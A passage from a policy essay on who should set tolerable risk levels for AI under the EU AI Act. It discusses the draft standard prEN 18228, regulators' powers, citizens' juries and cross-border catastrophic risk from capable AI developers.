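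The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but had not ruled on disclosing minutes, agendas and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 25 November she closed the case without finding maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

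Publishing the members' affiliations would take little effort and would settle the argument over who dominates, but it wouldn't give the members a mandate to make moral choices. A consumer expert has no more authority than a Microsoft engineer to decide what risk a care-home resident should bear. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly argues that more civil society members would bring in more viewpoints but probably wouldn't supply the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements.

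### What auditors and regulators can do

Defenders of prEN 18228 can reply that a written criterion is much better than an unwritten one. An auditor can check whether the company set it before testing, whether the evidence supports it and whether the product meets it. If the company loosened the limit after a bad result, the file should show that. But an auditor relying only on the standard can't reject a limit of 1 in 50 merely for being too high. Many providers of high-risk AI will also assess themselves, so the product may go on sale before any outside auditor sees the file.

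*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) predicted that standards bodies would either answer moral questions themselves, without the legitimacy to do so, or follow whatever consensus they could find and leave the hard choices to developers. prEN 18228 largely fits the second prediction. The paper proposed that standards should instead require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people in each setting can decide. A care home could then compare the two fall detectors, and residents' families could ask why it bought the worse one. Requiring such disclosure is probably the easiest improvement to make, but it does little for a job applicant, who can't choose which tool an employer uses.

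Regulators can also overrule a provider. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and governments or the European Parliament can object to one it has cited. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though it said in February 2026 that it had no plans to. The most useful power is in Article 82 of the Act, which requires a national authority to order a provider to deal with a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights.

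This is a check on lax criteria, but the authority has to discover the problem, perhaps only after someone is hurt. Authorities may also tolerate different levels of risk. If one country's authority intervened at 1 missed fall in 100 and another's only at 1 in 20, Europe would have national risk levels, but providers couldn't look them up as engineers can in the Eurocodes.

No committee could set one level of tolerable risk for exam software, border control and medical triage, so a general standard such as prEN 18228 should leave the level open. But committees can set levels for particular uses, and in robotics they have. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, limits how hard a robot may press against or bump into different parts of the body. The figures draw on a study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 adults until it began to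 hurt. The committee still had to decide that the onset of pain was the right limit, but anyone can see that decision and dispute it. A standard for fall detectors could similarly set a maximum rate of missed falls. prEN 18228 leaves room for this, since it notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

### Other people who could set the level

Public deliberation is one alternative. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) went further than the British government's workshops on self-driving cars by holding two citizens' juries in England. Each jury's 18 members spent five days considering when an AI system should explain its decisions if doing so made it less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy for recruitment and criminal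 justice.

These juries are good evidence that ordinary people can weigh such choices and distinguish between uses. But 36 people can't speak for a country, the organisers chose the scenarios, and nobody had to act on the verdicts. Juries would be more useful if a regulator had to adopt their recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

A survey of the people who would bear the risk has already influenced a regulator. In January 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an implant for treating obesity, although the device had missed one of its weight-loss targets in a trial. The agency had sponsored a survey of about 650 people with obesity on what risks they would accept for a given weight loss, and a group of them would have accepted the risks of this device. The method works for a product like this because the same person gets the benefit and the risk, and anyone who disagrees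 can decline the operation. With a recruitment tool, applicants bear most of the risk and the employer gets most of the benefit. A panel of applicants might set a standard so high that no tool could meet it, and a panel of employers would tend to set it too low.

A legislature has the clearest mandate, but it works slowly and tends to avoid setting numerical limits on risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe, but doesn't set a maximum probability. Congress did set a level in the Delaney Clause, and then took 38 years to exempt pesticides from it.

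Legislatures probably do better when they settle the principle and the burden of proof, and leave an agency to set the figures for each use and revise them in public. Britain is trying something like this with self-driving vehicles. Parliament set the careful-driver standard and left the details to ministers. Juries and panels could advise such an agency, and their advice would then have more effect than it has had so far.

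### Harms that cross borders

Letting societies choose their own level of risk fails when one country's choice puts people in other countries at risk. It works for buildings because a building that collapses in Lisbon doesn't hurt anyone in Helsinki. It works tolerably well for a fall detector or a recruitment tool, since each country can decide what to allow in its own care homes and offices.

Suppose ten countries each host one developer of very capable AI. Nine of them limit the chance that their developer causes a worldwide catastrophe to 1 in a million a year. The tenth accepts 1 in 1,000. If every developer is at its limit, the yearly risk to everyone is about:

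9 × 1/1,000,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1.009 in 1,000

Even if the nine cautious countries banned all their own developers, the total would fall by less than 1%. Stricter local rules protect Dutch workers from benzene, but they give these countries almost no protection in this case. They also give almost no protection from a model that anyone can download, since its developer follows one country's rules while its users may be in any other.

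Nuclear power caused this problem decades ago. British farmers had no say in how Soviet engineers ran the Chernobyl reactor, but fallout from the 1986 accident led Britain to restrict the sale of sheep from almost 10,000 farms, more than 2,000 kilometres away. Britain lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

For such risks, countries need a common limit strict enough for the more cautious ones to accept, and a way to check that the others comply. They don't have to agree on everything else first. The Chinese and European lists of AI harms differ greatly on political speech but overlap on chemical weapons and loss of control. A weaker fallback would be a treaty modelled on the Espoo Convention of 1991, which requires a country planning a project that could seriously pollute its neighbours, such as a nuclear power station, to notify them and take their comments into account. A similar treaty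 on AI would let other governments examine a developer's risk criteria before it released a model, but the developer's own government would still make the final decision.
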